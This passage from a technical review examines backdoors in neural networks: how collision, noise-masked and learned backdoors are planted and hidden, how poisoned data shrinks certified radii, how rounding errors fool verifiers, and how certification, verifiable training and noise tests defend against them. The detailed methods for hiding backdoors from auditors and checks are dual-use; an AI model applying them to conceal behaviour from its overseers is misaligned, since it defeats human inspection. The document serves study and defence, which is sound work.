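The harm a collision does depends on the application. The key can't turn a refused loan into an approved one. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that collisions could produce false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. For example, a system that compares embeddings to detect altered records would miss an alteration made with the key. In a photograph, though, adding a fixed pattern of noise usually leaves the object recognisable, and the correct answer is then the same for both versions.

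Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other. This leak matters less for a benign use the paper proposes, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who trained the model. Anyone can check the claim by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros. To prove ownership repeatedly, the trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker without revealing z.

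### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothes in ten categories. The first layer compressed the 784 pixels of each image to 256 numbers. They trained the later layers to produce an embedding, with a penalty that kept those layers close to the bi-Lipschitz condition. A linear classifier on the embedding was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. This is reasonable evidence that a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful.

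They then added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another randomly chosen boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within range, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

The demonstration provides little evidence about whether the backdoor is hidden, because the researchers didn't estimate the total variation distance for this network. By the author's calculation, √(m/n) is 0.57 at this size, and the strength formula gives about 0.02 even before accounting for the later layers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the close match. A trainer can always make the collision closer by pushing the inner products nearer to zero, but beyond a certain point the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

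Their tests on a single layer went well past that point. With 100 input entries and 10 to 30 outputs, the best change found by three search algorithms moved the output by 0.03 to 0.13. The key holder could make a change that moved it by only a few ten-billionths, which is more than a hundred million times less. An honest table of this size would practically never contain such a good vector, so an auditor with unlimited time could expose the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient auditor could, but they have no proof. They found that LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers z in small cases if the inner products are too close to zero.

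### Obfuscated networks

The 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a much wider class of networks, including language models, and hides the backdoor from an auditor who reads the weights. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. A backdoored network behaves differently from the original on triggered inputs, so scrambling alone isn't enough to hide the backdoor, and the construction combines it with other cryptographic tools. It converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, and converts the result back into a network.

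Bogdanov and colleagues note that such obfuscation probably exists, since it follows from well-founded assumptions. But it is impractical, and honest networks would have to be obfuscated too. At present, a network full of scrambled logic gates would look suspicious whether or not it had a backdoor.

### A backdoor masked by noise

Two papers from May 2026 attack practical image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts with a trained network, in which a feature encoder turns an image into a list of numbers and fully connected layers turn those numbers into a label. It alters only the fully connected layers.

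For each of these layers, the attacker picks a secret direction with few nonzero entries. They add random multiples of it to some of the weights, then cover this with ordinary random noise. The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every image, that shifts the encoder's output along the first secret direction. Each layer passes the signal to the next, and the last layer turns it into a high score for the attacker's chosen class.

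The theorem compares this network with a copy of the original that has only the noise. Telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA, which the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies on. This holds for any fixed number of layers, even if the auditor knows the original weights. As the layers get wider, an efficient auditor's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero. This guarantee can't be as strong as the usual cryptographic one, because sparse PCA can be solved in less than exponential time.

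The paper argues that the noisy copy is a fair standard of comparison because it gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector would have to pass it. The proof that the two networks agree assumes that the original classifies nearly all ordinary inputs by a clear margin. This assumption doesn't obviously cover triggered inputs, which are not ordinary. In the experiments, the two networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

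In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object that weights with added noise no longer come from any natural training process. This is a serious limitation when the original weights are public. A user who compares the two files will see that someone has changed the weights, and can reject the model without knowing whether the change is only noise.

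The experiments covered three kinds of network and three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column shows how often the trigger still worked after a defender had retrained the altered layers for 20 passes over a small set of clean images.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success | After retraining |
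|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
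| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack clearly works on modern networks, though less reliably on traffic signs, where success varied widely between runs. Three existing detectors did poorly, with average advantages of 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 (1 would be perfect), although the best reached 0.50 in two of the nine cases.

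However, the accuracy figures count against the claim of undetectability. On SVHN, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored copies averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have rejected most of the backdoored copies by measuring their accuracy, which would have worked better than any of the three detectors. The theorem implies that this gap should disappear as the layers get wider, so the theorem doesn't yet describe what an auditor would see at these sizes. The gap is much smaller for the Vision Transformers, at 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

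### Strengthening a direction the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by using a direction the network already relies on. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal representation leads from one class to the other. The researchers estimate that direction from sample images, keep its largest entries, and strengthen it in the weights of the last layer. They then compute a faint pattern that pushes images of the first class along it.

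They tested 16 pairs of classes on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. To see how much the altered weights contributed, they also applied each trigger to the clean network.

| Network | Images and classes | Trigger success, clean network | Trigger success, backdoored | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Blood cells, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
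| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| ResNet18 | Tissue, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 93% | 87% |
| ResNet18 | Tissue, background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Vision Transformer | CIFAR-10, automobile to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Vision Transformer | Tissue, adipose to background | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

In the first row, the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. In the last two rows, the trigger is essentially a natural adversarial example that would have worked on a clean network. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that clean networks are vulnerable too, but this vulnerability partly explains the high success rates in their headline results.

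They report that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can produce, missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a single image, produced patterns that also worked for many classes the backdoor did not target. But limiting the size of the weights seems to have worked better than they suggest. For lymphocytes and debris, it cut the trigger's success from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% on a clean network, while accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. For one pair of blood cells, success fell from 90% to 54%, against 49% on the clean network, and accuracy fell by one point.

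Eggen and colleagues don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 proof requires weights drawn from a known bell curve and a secret direction chosen at random. Trained weights follow no known distribution, and an auditor could estimate their direction because it separates two known classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still infeasible in practice, because honest training also produces strong directions, which a detector would keep flagging. The conjecture applies only to a user who has no clean network for comparison and can't train one. It also depends on how much the attacker strengthens the direction, and they have no rule for choosing a safe amount. For one pair of classes, a weak setting raised the trigger's success rate only from 19% on the clean network to 24%, while a very strong one raised it to 100% but lowered accuracy from 98% to 81%.

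Neither of the May papers measures backdoor strength, and it may well be below 1 in both. Both start with networks that had no robust training. Weng and colleagues found that PGD reduced the accuracy of such a network on CIFAR-10 to zero, using changes of about 8/255. The trigger in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* may change each pixel by up to 24/255. An outsider with the weights could therefore probably fool the network with smaller changes than the key holder uses. The key holder's advantage is that one pattern works on most images, whereas PGD computes a new change for each. Both attacks were tested only where the honest network was already easy to fool, so neither paper shows that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a deep network whose honest version is robust.

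### Backdoors that a network learns from data

Deep networks easily learn backdoors from poisoned data, but these backdoors can't have the secrecy of a signature. Kaneko proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can rerun the training and learn the same hidden rule just as accurately. If the poisoned model misses at most 5% of triggers and reacts to at most 5% of other inputs, the defender can expect a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

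Keeping a key secret doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, such as a system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels of the poisoned examples, and the same argument applies.

In Kaneko's main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One version of the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, and the other on a secret weight for every position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the four language models had these results (50% is chance).

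| Hidden rule | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new examples | Defender, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weight for every position | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

For the harder rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. The experiment shows only that this kind of training can't learn the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so another algorithm might succeed.

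A second experiment used rules that require up to ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. When the defender had no labelled examples and had to generate them with Piccolo, a tool that searches a model for likely triggers, the number needed grew with the complexity of the rule. Having to generate examples made no difference for rules with one or two strings, but with ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 examples. The attacker and the defender also had similar accuracy on three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and characteristic words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

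The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. A user who has never seen a triggered input may not know that the model is poisoned. The theorem also covers only rules that enter through the labels. It doesn't apply to the experiments by Weng and colleagues, where the attacker added a patch to correctly labelled images, because the information about the trigger was in the images themselves.

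An attacker who writes to the weights or chooses the random numbers used in training avoids this limit, but the key may not stay secret. The cosine backdoor, the collision backdoor and the one masked by noise all add a fixed pattern to the input, so anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can work out the pattern, however well the weights hide it. Kaneko cites work from 2024 in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a language model, so that no efficient method can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, that construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor may still be able to tell that the model has been altered.

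## Can certificates or random noise rule out a hidden backdoor?

A user can rule out hidden triggers up to a certain size for a given input by computing a certificate. If the certificate is correct, no change up to that size alters the model's answer on that input, regardless of who trained the model or what they hid in it. The user doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

### What the certificate covers

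A bank sees only the application that arrives, which may already contain a trigger. Suppose someone asks for $20,013 and the model approves. If the bank's certificate covers changes of up to $20, the model would also have approved $20,000, so the extra $13 made no difference. If the certificate covers changes of only up to $5, the model might have refused $20,000, and the applicant may have added the $13 to trigger the backdoor.

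In general, a certificate of radius r on the received input proves that no trigger of size r or less changed the decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision is right. Suppose a network labels a stop sign that has a large yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every similar picture. The certificate for that picture is then true even though the label is wrong. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, mention an earlier attack of this kind, which made large changes to an input so that a robust classifier would certify the wrong label.

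An input without a certificate may be safe, but the user can't tell. Counting certificates won't expose a backdoor that affects only inputs that would also lack certificates under an honestly trained model. The bank could send uncertified applications to a human, but if the certification method is weak, that might be most applications.

### Randomised smoothing

Methods such as convex relaxations have to analyse the network's internals, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the network's inputs and doesn't need to examine its internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved on two earlier analyses of this method and proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

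Let f be the delivered model. The user makes many copies of an input x and adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f gives most often on such copies. If f returns its most common class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, then no change with an l2 length below R can alter g's answer, where:

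R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f refuses 90% of the noisy copies of a loan application and approves the other 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If f refused 99% of them, R would be 1.16.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and 100,000 new ones to measure how common it is. They then replace the observed share with a lower bound, chosen so that a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If f refuses 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ. If the bound isn't above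 one half, the procedure abstains.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| σ | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Certified l2 radius | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A change of length 1 could move one pixel value across its whole range, or each of 1,000 values by 8 out of 255. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while an ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

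To reach these figures, the trainer has to train f on noisy images, because an ordinary network classifies them poorly. A dishonest provider could skip this step, but the bank would then see poor accuracy or small radii when it tested the smoothed classifier.

### Why the formula holds for a model built to deceive

The theorem makes no assumptions about f. To see why, suppose an attacker changes the input by δ. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Cohen and colleagues ask which f would do the most damage, given that it refuses at least 90% of the old cloud. The answer is a function that approves exactly where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, which is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that function, the share of refusals falls to:

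Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here Φ converts a point on the bell curve back into a share, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. With σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.3, the share can fall from 90% to 75% at worst. It can reach 50% at a length of 0.64, which is the certified radius. Even a trainer who writes every weight by hand can't push the share lower than this, because the bound holds for every possible function.

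In the signature backdoor, for example, if the key holder hides the signature in the lowest bits of the pixels, the trigger has an l2 length of at most about 0.09. Noise with σ = 0.25 changes a typical pixel by about 64 brightness levels. This scrambles the lowest bits, so almost none of the noisy copies carries a valid signature, and the smoothed classifier counts the honest model's answers. By the author's calculation, a certificate covers this trigger whenever the lower bound on the probability of the most common class is at least 64%.

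The certificate applies to g, which the user builds, while f keeps its backdoor. Smoothing uses only queries, but it is consistent with the earlier result that no efficient test can verify a model's robustness through queries alone, because it does not verify f. A bank that certified g and then used f for its decisions would have no protection.

The theorem also requires f to answer each noisy copy independently of the others. A provider that runs the model on its own servers could violate this condition by remembering the queries. Averaging 100,000 copies with σ = 0.25 recovers each pixel to within about 0.0008, a fifth of a brightness level. The provider could then check the recovered input for a trigger and answer the remaining queries accordingly. So the bank needs a copy of the model that it can run itself.

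### Which triggers are small enough?

The table gives the author's calculations of the greatest l2 length of several triggers from earlier sections. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, except in the last row, which uses the units of the random-feature network.

| Trigger | l2 length |
|---|---|
| Signature in the lowest bits of an image | 0.09 |
| Faint pattern of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 photograph | 1.7 |
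| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 photograph | 5.2 |
| Faint pattern of up to 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph | 12 |
| Cosine trigger with 388 changed entries | 39 |

With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 3.8 for σ = 1. Certificates can therefore cover the first trigger easily and the second with difficulty, but not the others at full strength.

Smoothing also fails on the cosine network, but for a different reason. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 3.9 in an input with 150,528 entries, while a random change of length 0.5 is enough to scramble that network's features. The noisy copies would split about evenly between the two answers, so the bank would get no certificates. The bank wouldn't be deceived, but it couldn't use the model with this defence even if the provider were honest.

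### A guarantee for scores

Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing as a way to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. They consider models that output a number from −1 to +1, such as a credit score. Let h be the delivered model, and let h_σ(x) be its average output on noisy copies of x. Let f* be the ideal model, which gives the average correct label for each input. Theorem 7.1 guarantees that, for any inputs x and y:

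|h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖

average error of h_σ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

The error is the absolute difference from f*, and d is the number of entries in an input. L limits how fast the ideal score can change, so two inputs a distance r apart have ideal scores that differ by at most Lr. The second inequality also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region.

The first inequality needs no assumptions about the data and holds for any h whose outputs are between −1 and +1. A trigger of length γ can move the averaged score by at most 3.84γ/σ, whatever backdoor the trainer has hidden. The user has to estimate the average from a sample. By the paper's bound, about 152,000 noisy copies are enough to get within 0.01 of it with a 0.1% chance of failure.

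The second inequality limits how much error the noise can add. The noise has a length of about σ√d, so the ideal score of a noisy copy can differ from the original's by roughly Lσ√d. The factor of 2 allows for copies that land outside the region. For an ImageNet-sized input (d = 150,528) and σ = 1, the extra error is up to 0.78 if L = 0.001 and up to 0.078 if L = 0.0001. An error of 0.78 would make the model nearly useless, since a model that always answers 0 has an error of at most 1.

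Both values of L are also too small for a realistic image task. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two images of this size are at most 388 apart, so L = 0.001 would mean that the ideal score varies by no more than 0.39 over all possible images. If some images deserve −1 and others +1, L must be at least 2/√d. The bound on the extra error is then at least 4σ, however many entries the input has. Keeping it below 0.1 requires σ to be at most 0.025, which is too little noise to guarantee much even against the trigger of length 0.09. (This argument is the author's.)

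The paper's example has the same weakness. It assumes L is at most d^(−3/4), which it interprets as an ideal score that barely changes when fewer than d^(3/4) binary entries flip. But with 150,528 entries of 0 or 1, such a score could vary by only 0.05 in total, so a model that ignored its input would do almost as well.

The accuracy bound is a worst case, however, and the user doesn't have to rely on it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the smoothness guarantee holds regardless, so the user can smooth the model and then measure its accuracy. The ImageNet results suggest that the actual loss of accuracy can be far smaller than the bound.

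Cohen and colleagues' condition is that f gives the same answer on most noisy copies of an input. An input can meet this condition even if it has an adversarial example nearby. In the signature backdoor, for example, every input has a trigger nearby, but random noise almost never produces one. This makes one of Goldwasser and colleagues' reasons for choosing scores over yes-or-no answers unconvincing. They expected the condition to fail for most inputs because each has an adversarial example nearby.

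### A missing term in the proof

The paper's proof of the first inequality, Lemma 7.6, contains a mistake that remains in the November 2024 version. With v = x − y, the proof assumes that ‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² is at most ‖v‖². But the difference also includes the term 2⟨u, v⟩, which can be much larger. In one dimension, with u = 10 and v = 1, the difference is 121 − 100 = 21, while ‖v‖² is 1.

The mistake leads to a false intermediate bound of e^(‖v‖²/2σ²) − 1. If x and y are 0.1σ apart, this bound allows the averaged output to change by only 0.005, but the averaged output of a model that returns the sign of a single entry can change by 0.08.

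The lemma itself is true, and a standard argument proves it with a better constant:

1. h_σ(x) and h_σ(y) are averages of the same function over two bell-shaped clouds, centred on x and y. Since h stays between −1 and +1, the averages can differ by at most the total area between the two density curves.
2. The clouds differ only along the line from x to y. It is therefore enough to compare two one-dimensional bell curves whose centres are r = ‖x − y‖ apart. They cross halfway, and the area between them is 2 × (2Φ(r/2σ) − 1).
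3. The expression in the outer brackets is the area under one bell curve within r/2 of its centre. The curve is never higher than 1/(σ√(2π)), so this area is at most r/(σ√(2π)).

Doubling this gives |h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (√(2/π)/σ) × ‖x − y‖. The constant is about 0.80/σ instead of 3.84/σ, so the same noise protects against triggers with nearly five times the norm.

Suppose h refuses 90% of the noisy copies of an application, with refusal counted as −1 and approval as +1, so the average is −0.8. A trigger has to raise the average to 0 to change the decision. The printed constant rules out triggers shorter than 0.21σ, and the corrected constant rules out those shorter than 1.00σ. The formula of Cohen and colleagues rules out those shorter than 1.28σ, because it accounts for the average changing more slowly when most copies get the same decision.

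### When the attacker knows the noise level

These guarantees all hold only when σ is large compared with the trigger. The bank can't easily keep σ secret from the provider, because a model meant for smoothing has to be trained with a suitable amount of noise. A provider who knows σ can design the backdoor to use larger triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues add that error-correcting codes can make the signature backdoor survive noise that is much smaller than the trigger.

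In that case, most noisy copies of a triggered input still activate the backdoor. The smoothed classifier gives the key holder's answer, and the user may even get a certificate for it. The theorem still holds, because the trigger has moved the input out of the region certified for the original answer. Certified regions with different answers can't overlap, so if the original and triggered applications each have a certified radius of 0.64, the trigger must be at least 1.28 long.

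The bank can add more noise, but the provider can then use larger triggers. More noise also destroys useful information. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the provider might hide a backdoor that users could neutralise only with enough noise to ruin the classifier. They hope users can notice such large changes to the input by other means, which seems plausible for a photograph covered in noise but less so for a sticker on a road sign.

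An attacker who only wants to prevent a decision has an easier task. A change slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the vote close to even, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction procedure will then often abstain. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. Using more copies reduces abstentions, but an attacker can compensate by bringing the vote closer to even.

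### Poisoned data that shrinks the radius

An outsider who supplies training data can also weaken certificates. Mehra and colleagues first tested poison designed for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it cut an ordinary network's accuracy on one class from 92.71% to 0.36%. With Cohen and colleagues' method, which trains on noisy images, it cut accuracy only from 88.84% to 88.38%.

Mehra and colleagues then designed poison to work against certified training. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. To choose the changes, the attacker simulates the victim's training and looks for those that most reduce the certified radius afterwards. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the poison reduced the average certified radius of the target class by more than 30%. It worked against three methods of training for smoothing. It also worked when the victim used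 a different method or network from the one the attacker had simulated.

This attack shrinks the certified radii, which leaves room for triggers that the certificate would otherwise have covered. The smaller radii are still correct for the user's model, but the user may blame them on the images rather than the data supplier. As a remedy, Mehra and colleagues stress the quality and curation of training data, which helps only users who control that data.

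### Rounding errors that hide a backdoor

Proofs about neural networks usually treat their weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 10¹⁷ and then subtracting 10¹⁷ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. The result depends on the order of the steps, and a trainer can build a network whose behaviour depends on that order too.

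Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this to make MIPVerify, a program meant to find the exact worst case, miss a backdoor. They took a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained robustly and added a backdoor that shifts every answer by one digit when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. The verifier checked changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, so the trigger was well within the range it covered. It calculated that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the clean network, when the true figure was 100%.

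The simplest version contains enormous weights that an inspector would notice at once. Zombori and colleagues also spread these weights over 20 or 50 layers. This made the weights look more ordinary, and the network still fooled the verifier in nearly every test. The researchers don't claim the result is undetectable.

Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by a tiny proportion, such as one part in a billion, before verification. This did not affect the classifier's accuracy, but it disrupted the exact cancellation that the backdoor needs. About half the time, the change disables the backdoor permanently. Otherwise, the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it, and in one such case it found the problem on 98.3% of test images. The user should then deploy the altered network, since that is the one the verifier checked. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical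 attacks to get around this repair.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found similar failures. They efficiently found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about an existing network. They also built networks that fooled a cautious verifier, which can leave some inputs undecided. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or allow a safe margin for it.

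Even that may not be enough if the verifier and the user's computer perform the calculation differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks that behave well in exact arithmetic and in some computing environments but switch classes in another. According to the paper, these networks mislead every known sound verifier. A certificate would therefore have to cover the calculation as the deployed system performs it. Zombori and colleagues add that if the hardware can vary the order of additions, the verifier has to allow for every possible order.

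Rounding errors can also produce false certificates in randomised smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give an example where it certifies a radius of 1.26 although there is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected method works for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as pixels, runs at essentially the same speed, and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. For the image classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so the problem seems to matter mainly when someone designs a model to exploit it.

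### Tampered noise

The user also has to trust the random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered the random number generator in a widely used software library so that the noise no longer followed a bell curve, but left the model and the certification code unchanged. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared the radii with those from proper noise. The last column shows the result of a standard test on 5,000 noise values, where a p-value below 0.01 counts as a sign of tampering.

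| Change to the noise | Images whose radius more than doubled | Largest increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative values made positive | 18% | 81 times | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Some negative values made positive | 5% | 18 times | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Some values moved towards zero | 4% | 6 times | 0.045 |

An overstated radius matters because adversarial examples become common just outside the true one. When Cohen and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers, they succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

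Dahiya and colleagues emphasise both the factor of 81 and the difficulty of detection, but these results come from different changes to the noise. The change that produced the factor of 81 is obvious to anyone who tests the noise, while the one that passed the test never increased a radius more than about sixfold. Their criticism of existing standards is more persuasive. Three of the official US tests for random number generators caught every tampered version when given a million bits at a time. But the official guidance allows as few as 100 bits for these tests, and the subtler changes became detectable only above about 100,000 bits.

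They propose that standards for machine learning require several different tests of the noise, using about 100,000 values, after the software has shaped it into a bell curve. No single test reliably caught every kind of tampering. Running such tests continuously would be too slow, so they suggest separate checks for approving a system and for monitoring it in use. They also want designers of critical systems to include the code that shapes the noise among the components that must be trusted. For the bank, this means generating the noise with software that the model's provider did not supply and cannot change.

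## Can a backdoor be prevented or removed without being found?

A bank wouldn't need to detect backdoors if it could make sure that its provider trained the model honestly, or if it could treat the model in a way that would destroy any backdoor but do little harm to a clean model. Researchers have proposed methods of both kinds, but each works only against some ways of planting a backdoor, or only for simple tasks.

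### Proving that the training was honest

In verifiable training, the provider delivers the model with a proof that it came from running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The bank can check the proof efficiently, and a provider who departed from the algorithm would almost certainly fail the check. This would stop the signature backdoor, because the agreed algorithm doesn't add a signature check to the model. It wouldn't help if the agreed data were already poisoned.

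Nor would it stop the cosine backdoor, because a provider who tampers only with the random numbers can still give a valid proof. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- The provider proves that it sampled them honestly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

Instead of sending all the numbers, the bank could send a short random seed and name a standard program that expands it into them. It should wait until the data and settings are final, because a provider who knew the seed earlier could choose the data and settings to suit it. If the provider supplies a proof instead, the proof has to establish where the numbers came from, because no efficient test of the numbers themselves would expose the cosine backdoor.

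Servers can use a coin-flipping protocol to generate random bits together. Each server picks a random string and sends the others a sealed version, which it can open later but not alter. Once all the sealed strings have arrived, the servers open and combine them, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The result is random if at least one server is honest, because the others had to choose their strings without seeing its string.

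Proofs of this kind require considerably more work from the provider than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that better technology will reduce this work, but they see a more serious problem in the remedies' assumption that the bank already knows which algorithm it wants. Many customers also pay for the provider's expertise. If the provider chooses the algorithm, a proof that it ran the algorithm faithfully doesn't show that the algorithm is harmless. The provider could propose a network design that already contains a signature check, and generating the random numbers honestly would make no difference. The 2022 paper leaves this case to future work.

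The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes how a backdoor can be built into a network's structure rather than its weights. For example, an extra branch can watch for a pattern in the input and override the answer. In one experiment cited in the survey, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights. Inspecting the design might reveal the branch, but only 37% of the professional reviewers in a study by the same group noticed one. Childress and colleagues add that a compiler, which translates a finished model into instructions for a particular chip, can insert a backdoor after training. The proof would therefore have to cover the compiled file that the bank runs.

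### Why further training can leave a backdoor in place

The bank could also train the delivered model a little further on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. Theorem 5.7 of the 2022 paper shows that the provider can block this by turning any network N into a network N′ that gives the same answer on every input but has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent never changes it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property persistence.

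The proof uses networks of threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The provider puts three copies of N side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, the unit checks whether:

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Suppose someone changes a single weight. If the weight is inside one of the copies, at most one vote changes, and the other two still decide the answer. If it is in the output unit, the three votes still agree and add up to 0 or 3, so any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same answer. Changing the multiplier on one vote to any value above −1/2 also leaves the answer the same, because the other two votes contribute 2 and the threshold is 3/2.

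So no small change to a single weight alters the answer on any input. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of such a change on the loss, so every entry is zero for any loss that depends only on the network's answers, including the robust loss. Adversarial training would therefore leave N′ and any backdoor in it unchanged.

In practice, the theorem is weaker than it sounds. The output of a threshold network jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient is already zero almost everywhere. This is why people don't normally train such networks by gradient descent. The three copies are needed only for the exceptional inputs that put some unit exactly at its threshold. A bank that tried to train N′ would also notice immediately that the weights weren't changing.

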